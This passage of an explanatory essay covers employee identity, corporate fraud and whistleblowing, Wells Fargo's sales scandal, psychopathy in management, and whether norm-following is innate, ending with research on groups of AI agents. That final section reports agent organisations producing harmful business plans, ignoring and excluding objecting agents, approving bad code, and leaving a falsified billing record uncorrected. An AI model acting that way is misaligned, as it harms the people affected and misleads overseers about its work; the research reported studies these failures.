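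An employer may therefore save money by turning outsiders into insiders, even if the process is expensive. At West Point, the US Army's academy, new cadets give up their clothes and hair on the first day and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. Akerlof and Kranton argue that armies rely on identity because effort is hardest to observe in battle, where it matters most. They also see a role for harsh punishment, which keeps the few who never adopt the army's ideal from setting an example to the rest.

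The model also gives employers a reason to watch people less closely. If a supervisor reports on workers, they see him as part of management and become outsiders, who need more pay for the same effort. If he doesn't, they see him as one of their own and identify with their workgroup. The group's standard is lower than the firm would like but may be higher than an outsider's. This resembles the resentment of control in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, but here an employer who watches less closely also gets a group that may cover for its members.

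It is harder to show that identity motivates effort. In a 1991 American survey, 82 percent of employees rejected the statement that they had little loyalty to their organisation, and 90 percent said they were proud to work for it, but people can say these things and still put in little effort. Akerlof and Kranton admit that the survey doesn't explain where the loyalty comes from, and that a workgroup keeping to its own standard looks from outside exactly like selfish people in a repeated game. They favour identity as the explanation mainly because of what workers told researchers who spent time with them.

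### How many companies commit fraud

Loyal staff can also help a company deceive outsiders. Securities fraud, which means misleading investors, usually needs the cooperation or silence of several people who know the true figures. Successful frauds stay hidden, so counting only the exposed ones underestimates the total.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen broke up in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors and face unusually close scrutiny. Suppose that 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies were equally prone to fraud. If the extra scrutiny exposes 90 frauds in the first group while normal scrutiny exposes 30 in the second, normal scrutiny finds at most a third of all frauds, and less if the new auditors also missed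 some.

Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate is also a third, from which they calculate that about 10 percent of large listed American firms commit securities fraud in an average year. Their 2014 draft put detection at a quarter and the share of firms at one in seven, so the estimates depend a good deal on the details. They also assume that Andersen's clients were typical. If those clients were twice as prone to fraud as other companies, the counts in the example would mean that normal scrutiny finds up to two-thirds of frauds.

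A fraud rate of ten percent a year is roughly twenty times the rate at which listed companies go bankrupt or into liquidation. Most firms evidently survive their frauds, at least for a while, and their investors bear much of the loss.

### Who reports it

Auditors and regulators are paid to catch corporate fraud, but they miss a lot of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked at every reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Dyck and colleagues' 2007 working paper, employees exposed 19 percent of them, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of the stock market, exposed 6 percent. People with a formal duty to look for fraud found only 35 percent of cases before Congress tightened the law in 2002 and slightly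 more than half afterwards, so the stricter law seems to have helped.

Employees who report wrongdoing mostly get nothing for it. Business Ethics (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". Those who report anyway seem to be following a norm, although some may have wanted revenge or feared prosecution. Fraud against the government is the exception, because American law lets a person who brings the evidence keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that this reward helps explain when employees come forward, and that it did not produce more frivolous suits. These findings show no sign that the reward weakened employees' moral motives for reporting.

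Most employees who know of a fraud probably don't expose it. If normal scrutiny catches a third of frauds and employees expose 19 percent of those, employees expose about 6 percent of all frauds. If 20 employees know of a typical fraud and each decides independently, each has about a 0.3 percent chance of exposing it. The number 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out people who objected privately, resigned, or tipped off an auditor who then got the credit. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's picture of a population in which nearly everyone spends their own resources on punishing violators, unless most of the 20 saw the fraud as normal business.

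Employees seem more willing to report a colleague who steals from the company. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated, from 143 countries and territories. Accounting Today reports that 43 percent came to light through a tip. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they reported about 24 percent of all cases, and most of the other tips came from customers and suppliers. The typical fraud had run for a year before it was discovered. The median loss was 104,000 dollars, but a few very large cases raised the average to 1.46 million.

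ACFE also says that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year, but this is the examiners' estimate and nobody has measured it. Security Magazine (2010) reported the same figure sixteen years earlier, which suggests it is a rule of thumb. Fraud examiners may also overestimate how common fraud is. If the figure were right, a company with a 5 percent profit margin would lose as much to fraud as it made in profit and still stay in business.

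### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Thousands of ordinary employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, cheated to meet sales targets. For years the bank pressed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, aiming for eight per household. Staff who missed their quotas risked losing their jobs. Many opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and some moved customers' money into them without permission or invented email addresses to complete the forms. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay 185 million dollars in penalties. It estimated then that it might have opened about 2.1 million deposit and credit card accounts without consent, and it later raised the figure to 3.5 million.

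Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts the first step, since the bank rewarded the number of accounts and could not easily measure whether customers wanted them. But staff knew that opening an account in somebody's name without asking was wrong, and the bank had an ethics code, a hotline and investigators. Staff broke the norm partly because the sales target put honest employees at a disadvantage. Those who sold only what customers needed fell behind colleagues who cheated, and might leave or lose their jobs, while new recruits learned what successful colleagues did.

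The controls caught many people but did not change the target. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, roughly 1 percent of its branch staff a year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, said this 1 percent did not reflect the bank's culture, but his figure counted only the people the bank had caught and dismissed. If those 5,300 had opened all 2.1 million suspect accounts, each would have opened almost 400, so many others were probably involved, although some of the accounts may have been genuine. A 2017 investigation for the board blamed the sales culture and the division's leaders, who had resisted outside scrutiny. Former employees told reporters they had lost their jobs after calling the hotline.

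Nothing suggests that Wells Fargo had hired people with unusually weak consciences, and the same staff might have behaved well at a bank without the quotas. The bank survived. It kept taking deposits and making loans throughout, dropped the sales targets, and paid a further 3 billion dollars in 2020 to settle with federal authorities.

### Psychopathy in the population and among managers

Other people would cheat even without such pressure. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness, lack of guilt and a readiness to manipulate others, often with impulsiveness. It comes in degrees, so the number of psychopaths depends on where researchers draw the line and how they measure it. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths. When they used only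 studies based on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical measure, the estimate was 1.2 percent. That is close to the 1 percent on which Byrnes relies, but the estimate from all 15 studies is more than four times his figure.

The figures for managers are much less reliable. A widely repeated claim that about 4 percent of executives are psychopaths comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), a study of 203 people whose companies had picked them for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9 percent, reached the usual clinical threshold. They were not a random sample, and even in a random sample of that size, eight cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent.

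Which estimate is right matters in practice. If 1 percent of managers are psychopaths, a company with 20 senior managers has an 18 percent chance of employing at least one. At 4 percent, the chance is 56 percent. At either rate, a large economy will have many companies with such a person near the top, and those companies need some protection other than that person's conscience.

### Whether organisations screen out callous people or promote them

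Skade suggested that more sociopathic people find it easier to reach the higher ranks. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined earlier research to test a similar idea, that people with psychopathic tendencies more often become leaders, and to examine how well they lead. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the analysis covered 92 studies and found such people only somewhat more likely to become leaders. Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

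The results differed between men and women. According to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief, psychopathic tendencies in men were associated with a slightly better chance of becoming a leader and slightly higher effectiveness, but with less transformational leadership, which relies on inspiring and developing staff. In women, they were associated with lower effectiveness and had little relation to the chance of becoming a leader. Landay and colleagues concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown".

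Even a weak link between callousness and leadership can matter at the extremes. If callousness and the tendency to become a leader both followed bell curves with a correlation of only 0.1, and a tenth of people became leaders, the most callous 1 percent of the population would make up about 1.5 percent of leaders. That is half as much again as their share of the population, but still a small minority. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption for illustration. The studies measure tendencies that most people have to some degree, so they are weaker evidence about the rare person with no conscience at all.

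Callous people don't seem to rise by doing better work. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people and found that those higher in psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain) performed worse at their jobs. A company that judged performance accurately would therefore hold them back somewhat, without testing anyone's character. At least among men, callous people aren't held back, which suggests that promotion often rewards something else, such as confidence or charm.

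Formal screening does little to help. ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) notes that only 4 percent of the cases in the latest ACFE report involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction, so even a perfect check of criminal records would have stopped at most that share. Employers dismissed 68 percent of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases, but by then the typical fraud had lasted a year.

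Landay and Harms think the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but their conclusion is less comforting than the word "overblown" suggests, because they also think organisations are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when they choose leaders. They interpret the different result for women as a penalty for behaving in ways people expect of men. If that is right, colleagues and employers can recognise callous conduct and hold it against someone, but they do so much less often when the person is a man.

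## Whether the motives are innate or learned

Colleagues who object to callousness more in a woman than in a man have presumably learned to do so. It is less clear whether they also had to learn to care about norms at all. If people come to care because they grow up among others they must coordinate with, as Barnett thinks, other intelligent agents in a similar position might come to care too. But if caring depends on a drive that evolution built into the human brain, an agent without that drive might learn every rule and follow the rules only when it benefited from doing so.

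Today's language models may be a partial exception. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behavior he attributes to Approval Reward, because they learn largely by imitating people. He takes no position on whether this behavior would last in more powerful models.

### What is supposed to be inborn

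Nearly everyone agrees that people learn what their norms require, so the dispute is mostly about whether the motive to follow them is innate or learned. Byrnes holds a middle position. He thinks a child who learns to bow and a child who learns to shake hands are both born with the drive that makes them want to get it right.

Some researchers think people inherit more than that. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024) describes an influential model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which people have two inborn mechanisms that deal only with norms. The first detects signs that a norm exists, such as anger at somebody's conduct, and works out what the norm requires. The second stores the norm and makes the person want to obey it and to punish those who don't.

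The psychologist Heyes thinks people can manage without either mechanism. In her view, they inherit a strong general ability to learn, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more sensitivity to social rewards, such as smiles, than their primate ancestors had. They learn the rest, including guilt and indignation, from other people. Her example is a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for the smiles. After many repetitions, standing up feels good in itself, and she would do it without expecting any reward.

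Heyes is therefore closer to Byrnes than the words "learned" and "innate" suggest. Both start from an inborn pleasure in other people's approval. Byrnes thinks a special circuit produces it, while Heyes thinks the brain learns from a smile much as it learns from food. Barnett, who expects inborn motives to be mostly physical, is further from both.

Heyes proposes testing these views by comparing children's skills with what they have had a chance to learn. If a child shows a skill before her surroundings could have taught it, she probably inherited it. Even a skill that appears early may be learned if her surroundings offered enough to learn it from.

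### Copying pointless steps

Children often copy actions that visibly achieve nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, an adult gets a reward out of a transparent box, using some steps that don't help. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces the first demonstration to a study of three- and four-year-olds who copied the useless steps along with the useful ones. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a functionless pin 161 times after watching someone twist it.

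One explanation that doesn't involve norms is that children wrongly believe the useless steps matter, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls causal confusion. But older children copy more, even though they should be harder to confuse. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* reports that this copying appears between 18 months and three years of age and keeps increasing into adulthood. An adult who waits at a pointless traffic light in an experiment may be doing something similar.

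Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, looked for a social motive for copying. They gave 94 children aged five to eight five trials each with familiar objects, so the children had little reason to be confused about how the objects worked. The children still copied many useless actions, and older children copied more. The older ones also copied more after a live demonstration than after a video, which suggests that they cared about the person as well as the task. But they copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. This fits poorly with Byrnes's view that eye contact triggers the wish for approval especially strongly, although one study of copying is a limited test of his theory.

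*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied antisocial demonstrators as readily as kind ones until they learned that the task had more than one solution, after which they preferred the kind demonstrator's method. Children may at first copy just to learn how something works, and let their feelings about people guide them only once they know they have a choice.

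In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, Berl and Hewlett (2015) found that people's use of over-imitation varied. They gave Aka hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu, in the Central African Republic a task similar to those in earlier studies. If over-imitation were a fixed part of human nature, it should look much the same everywhere. Early studies outside the West found little difference, but Berl and Hewlett point out that those populations had long been in close contact with Western cultures.

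### Children who enforce the rules

Children may copy others in order to learn, but it is harder to explain in this way why they correct others. In experiments that Heyes reviews, an adult shows a child how to do something and a puppet then does it differently. Three-year-olds object, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!", although the puppet's mistake does them no harm. By age six, children will give up something of their own to punish a person who divided resources unfairly between two others.

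Supporters of an inborn norm mechanism point out that nobody needs to teach children to protest when someone breaks a norm. Heyes replies that adults reveal their attitudes without meaning to teach. Western parents reading a picture book with a child, for instance, mention fairness more often when they explain why members of one's own group deserve help. Children may be able to learn enough from three years of such remarks. To test this, researchers would have to record what children hear before they first protest, and supporters of inborn mechanisms have rarely offered such evidence.

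Children also confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it was not allowed. Children also disapprove of animals that are unusual for their species. Heyes takes this as evidence against a mechanism that deals only with norms, because it should distinguish what people demand from what they merely tend to do.

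Adults make a similar mistake. In a survey of 30 European countries, people who thought a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was common also tended to think it more justifiable. The survey doesn't show which belief comes first, because people who already excuse an act may assume that others do it. But if thinking an act is common does make people more tolerant of it, kickbacks that spread through a purchasing department would gradually come to look acceptable, even to clerks who gained nothing from them.

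### Comparisons with other apes

Chimpanzees copy too, but more selectively. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, chimpanzees that can't see how a box works copy every step about as often as children do. When they can see that some steps are useless, they tend to skip those, while children go on copying them. Bonobos and orangutans also go straight for the reward.

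So the apes can copy the useless steps, but don't. This is probably the best evidence that humans inherit something relevant that other apes lack. It is not conclusive, because the children have also spent years with adults who smile when a child copies them, and the demonstrator is usually human, so only the children are watching a member of their own species. A fairer test would compare children with apes that people had raised in a similar way. Even a clear difference in that test would not show what humans inherit, because Heyes could attribute it to a stronger taste for social rewards, and Byrnes to his circuit.

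Some other animals also punish. Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food, and wasps, mole rats and fairy wrens attack members of their own species that fail to cooperate. Rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight. Heyes concludes that the pleasure people take in punishing is much older than human norms. Punishing on behalf of somebody else might be unique to humans.

She doubts that people do this often. Studies in more natural settings find that Westerners rarely accept a loss to punish a wrong done to someone else when no one is watching. In small-scale societies, people rarely accept such a loss unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Participants in laboratory games know that an experimenter will see what they do, and may want to make a good impression. That could partly explain why so many of Fehr and Gächter's students punished somebody.

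This criticism partly supports Byrnes, because Approval Reward should produce a wish to impress the experimenter. But his explanation also depends on imagined approval being strong enough to keep people enforcing norms in private, and the evidence suggests that it often isn't.

### Approval and the brain's reward system

Brain scans show that approval is rewarding in much the same way as money. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned people as they won money in a gambling task and, in a separate task, as they read descriptions of their own character that they believed came from strangers. Winning money and reading praise activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a deep brain region important for reward.

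Heyes describes similar results for agreement. In several studies, people rated faces or pieces of music and then learned what others had thought. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Another study found that people used the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms to learn which option a group preferred and to learn which of two boxes earned more points.

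These results support the idea that people value approval, but not that they are born valuing it. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, yet winning money activates the reward system because people have learned what it can buy. They could learn to value a stranger's good opinion in the same way. If anything, the shared mechanisms favor Heyes's claim that people use general-purpose learning for norms, but they also fit Byrnes's view that an inborn social signal feeds into the same learning system that food and pain do.

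### Byrnes's proposed circuit

An inborn drive for approval is harder to explain than hunger. The brain can detect an empty stomach directly, but genes can't encode the fact that a particular colleague has just heard about a bribe. People learn about colleagues and bribes during their lives, mainly in the cortex. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, places the inborn drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, older regions that have no access to what those concepts mean. He proposes a way to connect the drives to the learned concepts.

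The process begins with simple inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact, which switch on a signal that another person is present. Other brain areas learn to predict that signal, so thinking of someone can switch it on, just as hearing about a spider can make a person nervous. The signal then briefly shuts out information about the person's own bodily state. If the clerk's brain represents displeasure at that moment, the displeasure is probably his colleague's. Since he has learned from experience what his own displeasure is like, the older regions of his brain can register hers without understanding bribes.

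The circuit then turns her feeling into a reward or punishment for him. In simplified form,

*R* = *f* × *a* × *v*

where *v* is how pleased she seems, *a* is how important the encounter feels to him, and *f* is positive if he sees her as a friend and negative if he sees her as an enemy. A friend's pleasure is therefore rewarding and an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant. This would explain compassion and spite, but not yet the wish for approval. Byrnes's answer is that the circuit responds most strongly when someone looks at him or speaks to him, and at such moments she is usually thinking about him. So he comes to want her to be pleased with him in particular.

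Most of this is hypothesis. Byrnes is sure that the brain has inborn reactions to other members of the species and that it learns to predict them. He is fairly confident about the shift of attention, but calls the specific social instincts "much more new and speculative". He can only guess where the signal for another person's presence arises, and doesn't know where the neurons for friend and enemy are. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he said he was giving only a rough idea of the kinds of algorithm researchers should look for.

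Animal experiments give Byrnes's view limited support. Rats free trapped companions, but only those they feel friendly towards. Byrnes concedes that something simpler, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat, could explain this. Brain scans of people can't easily settle the matter either. In an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscientist explains that the hypothalamus is too small for functional MRI to show it well. Byrnes suggests finding the brain's inborn face detector, then testing one by one the cell groups it connects to. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would also help.

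He also used to think that people want approval from those they like or admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone they feel is important to interact with, unless they see that person as an enemy. If so, a clerk will want the approval of a powerful manager even if he doesn't particularly admire him. That would make the drive a less dependable protection for institutions, because a corrupt manager's power over his staff would be enough to make them want to please him, even if they didn't respect him.

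### Differences between societies

How fairly people behave varies between societies, which suggests that they don't inherit a fixed sense of fairness. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) used games in which people divided money with an anonymous partner. Most participants lived in small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers. Offers were higher where people bought more of their food instead of producing it. Followers of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, also offered more, though not in every game, and people in larger communities punished low offers more.

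Anonymous sharing with strangers therefore seems to depend heavily on what people are used to. Someone who regularly trades at a market has learned how to treat strangers. Markets may also grow more easily where people already treat strangers fairly, and the study can't rule this out.

In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) gave students in many countries a die-roll task in which they reported their own rolls for money. They compared the students' claims with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. The index used data from years earlier, when the students were too young to have influenced it. Students from countries with more rule-breaking tended to claim more. This makes it more likely that a dishonest society teaches dishonesty, although the attitudes of older generations could also have shaped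 both the institutions and the students. Even in the countries with the most rule-breaking, students claimed clearly less than they could have.

Both studies are evidence against a fixed inborn level of fairness or honesty, but not against Byrnes's account. If people are born wanting to fit in, they should adopt whatever is normal around them, and societies should differ. But an account based entirely on learning predicts the same thing. The UN diplomats who kept their home countries' parking habits in New York fit both accounts equally well.

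Byrnes suggests looking for evidence of innate motives in the differences between people within a society. He argues that if people sought status only because they had learned it was a good idea, everyone in the same culture would seek it to a similar degree. Since some people care about it much more than others, he suspects an inborn drive that varies in strength. But people in the same society have different parents, schools and friends, so the differences between them can also come from learning. The evidence from psychopathy is ambiguous in the same way. Byrnes attributes psychopathy to a weak physical response to other people, while Heyes points to research in which psychopaths also learn poorly in situations unrelated to norms.

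Every known society has norms, but Heyes argues that this need not mean the mechanism behind them is inborn, because all societies need to cooperate and may have found similar solutions independently. The importance of norms also does not prove that they have a mechanism of their own. Reading, for example, is essential in much of the world, but writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read.

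### Why evolution might favor a drive

Byrnes's evolutionary argument is that people need to care about norms for their own sake because they don't plan well enough to do without that motive. A perfect planner could keep norms whenever that benefited him and break them whenever it was safe.

An invented example shows how accurately a planner would have to judge his risks. Suppose a hunter has 100 chances to hide meat from his group, and nobody would find out in ten of them. Each theft gains him a day's food, but if he is discovered he loses five days' worth of other people's help, a net loss of four. A perfect planner steals only the ten safe times and ends up ten days' food ahead of a man who never considers stealing. A planner who mistakes one in 20 of the risky chances for a safe one also gains ten days' food from the safe thefts, but he loses 18 on average from the others, which leaves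 him eight days worse off than if he had never stolen.

In this example, calculating benefits only someone who misjudges fewer than one in 36 of the risky chances. If the hunter depends on his group so much that discovery would lose him 20 days' worth of help, the limit falls to about one in 171. Norms may also have benefits that nobody in the group understands, as when a way of preparing food removes a poison, and a man who follows them without asking why still gets those benefits.

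By this argument, honest habits can work better than calculation, but they need not be inborn. Parents could train a child never to consider stealing, and she would avoid the same mistakes. An inborn drive would have an advantage mainly before training took effect, or among people whose parents did not train them. The example also suggests that a much better planner than a human would gain less from such a drive, or nothing. Barnett's expectation that other intelligent agents would come to share human motives is therefore weakest for the most capable agents.

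### Which findings separate the positions

The comparison with apes best distinguishes the positions. Apes are intelligent and live in groups, so the comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that any intelligent animal would acquire human motives by living among others. The tendency to confuse what is common with what is right counts against the norm mechanisms that Sripada and Stich proposed, and that *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* also describes, but not against the accounts of Byrnes or Heyes. Early protest, brain scans and differences between societies are compatible with both accounts.

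Byrnes and Heyes make different predictions about children who rarely get a smile or a hug for behaving well. Heyes should expect these children to care much less about norms, because they had little from which to learn the motive. Byrnes should expect a smaller difference, because the drive would be intact, though the children might want approval from different people. Such children have usually been neglected in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of missing approval.

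For other kinds of agent, the disagreement over whether these motives are innate or learned matters less than it first appears. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by working as reward and punishment. This works only for someone who already finds approval rewarding. Even if Heyes is right that people learn nearly everything else, an agent indifferent to approval could live among people who praised honesty and learn only that praise is sometimes useful.

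## How groups of AI agents behave

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so a model working alone will often turn down work that a decent employee would refuse. But an organisation also needs members who notice when the group is going wrong and do something about it. Researchers have recently begun to test for this in AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails or running programs.

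### One agent against an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organisations made up of copies of the same model. Both were given the same 12 tasks, designed so that the most profitable solution would be harmful. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, and most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

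Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy. Each drew on a case that an American federal agency had brought against a company, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests or the false accounts at Wells Fargo. A client asked for a plan to raise profits or cut costs. The agents included managers, specialists in subjects such as cost analysis, and interns who each did a single job such as searching the web. They discussed the request by email, and a communication director then wrote the proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and was told to simulate their discussion before writing.

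Seven AI models from different companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues averaged the grades and rescaled them from 0 to 1. The business score covered six qualities, including originality, savings and speed. The ethics score covered eight principles, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, adapted from the "constitution" that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. A low ethics score therefore means a proposal departs from Anthropic's own published rules.

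The two software tasks needed no graders, because Shen and colleagues could run the finished programs. One program chose 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. Its goal was to attract as many views as possible, and its ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

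On average, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. The difference was large in the loan task, where a bank wanted 25 percent more profit from consumer lending and said its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who kept refinancing their loans and paying late fees. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable people and suggested financial education instead. An organisation proposed to find customers in areas where households earned less than 45,000 dollars, keep them refinancing, and prepare documents to defend the plan against regulators.

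Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the organisations on the seven-point ethics scale. Refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and a poor business score, explained about a fifth of this difference, and the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left them out. AI graders might also reward cautious wording, so the team asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters didn't know which system had written each proposal, and they also judged the organisations' proposals worse, at 0.38 against 0.72. But only one person rated each proposal, and the ratings agreed only moderately with the AI grades.

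These organisations did not collapse, and they served their clients better than a single agent did while working towards a harmful end. None of the agents stood to gain from the harm, unlike the clerk, who gains from a kickback. A group can apparently behave worse than its members would alone, even when none of them has a selfish reason to.

### How concerns got lost

The agents' messages suggest that dividing the work caused much of the problem. An agent preparing financial projections for the bank did not consider whom the loans would hurt. Agents with broader roles did raise such concerns, as did nearly every agent that worked alone and so handled the whole problem.

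In one run of the news task, an agent wrote that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked false stories first. As a result, 88 percent of the 50 recommended articles were misinformation. In the matching run, the single agent's program recommended 20 percent misinformation, also well above the 5 percent the task allowed. The organisation's result looks more like a misunderstanding that nobody checked for than a decision to deceive readers.

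According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a team of agents often does worse than one agent, and that teams do best when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. Whether a loan scheme is fair depends on how its parts fit together, so a team could do each part well and still miss that the scheme is unfair.

Some agents in the consultancy objected, but their colleagues ignored the emails, carried on with their own parts, and left the objectors out of later messages. Others added warnings to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. In the software team, reviewers could reject a colleague's code but tended to run the existing tests and approve it. One agent built a fairly balanced ranking system, then approved a colleague's plan that favored misinformation.

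Adding agents to a group can make it more or less careful, depending on whether one objection can block a plan. Suppose each agent has a 30 percent chance of objecting to a harmful plan, independently of the others. A single agent would go ahead 70 percent of the time. If any one of ten agents can block the plan, it goes ahead only 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent, of the time. If the others can drop the objectors and carry on, it goes ahead unless all ten object, which almost never happens. The consultancies worked much like the group that drops its objectors. The difference between the two groups would be smaller with real agents, because copies of one model probably tend to object to the same plans. The power to block a plan also helps little if nobody uses it, as the software reviewers show.

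The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar failure in an invented service company. Five agents, with jobs such as finance and engineering, handled an outage at an important customer that lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. Each agent shortened the explanation to fit its own job, and the next one built on the shortened version. The billing record ended up showing that the outage clock had stopped in time to avoid both. All five agents received decisive evidence to the contrary in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same events did not make the mistake.

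The author tried several scenarios before one produced this result. The agents stayed honest when the temptation to cover something up was obvious, and when they all shared one document, they behaved like a group editing a single note. The experiment therefore shows that such drift can happen, but not how often it would.

### How much depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had evaluated for safety as an agent. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's.

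| Tasks | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News articles | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

In the consultancy and hospital tasks, the ethical gap and the business advantage both almost disappeared with the newer model, so a client would have gained little by using an organisation instead of one agent. In the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the gap between the two stayed the same. A few Opus 4.5 organisations also wrote very unethical proposals in two consultancy tasks, about a car plant and an election campaign. Better behaviour by one agent can carry over to a group, but it is hard to say when it will from so few kinds of task.

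The results for other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in an organisation, so there was little room for a gap. Organisations of GPT-5-mini did badly at business because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI had not trained its models on Anthropic's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them by OpenAI's published rules. They again found a gap in only some scenarios.

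How the agents were organised mattered much less than the model. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, arranged in hierarchies, around a central hub, as equals or at random. These arrangements had only small effects on the scores. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a larger effect. Even a few such agents lowered the ethics score without a matching gain for the business.

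These results give some support to Skade's view that an organisation's character comes from its members. They suggest that if AI agents replaced the 200 purchasing clerks, the choice of model would matter more than the organisation chart. But the 90 consultancies differed in size, roles and who could write to whom, not in audits, penalties or the right to stop a proposal. Economists expect rules of the latter kind to restrain selfish members.

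### A shared lake and a common fund

Shen and colleagues' agents had no conflicting interests. Other researchers have had language models play the kind of game economists use with people, in which each player can gain at the group's expense.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which agents share a renewable resource. In one version, they fish in a lake. Each month, for up to 12 months, they privately choose how much to catch and then talk. In other versions, they graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute.

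As an invented example, suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. Five agents can take 10 tons each every month, or 120 tons each over a year. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain after the first month and 20 after the second. Those 20 tons double to 40, which the agents take in the third month, and each ends up with 32 tons in total. Even a selfish agent should want to avoid this if it can foresee the collapse and expects the others to hold back too.

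Most of the early models did badly. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, summarise the GovSim result as smaller models consistently using up the resource despite good intentions. One possible reason is poor foresight. *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025) describes a prompt designed to test this by telling each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink. The prompt helped in the original experiments, so at least some of the overfishing probably came from failing to predict the result, whereas overfishing among human fishermen is usually a sign of greed or distrust.

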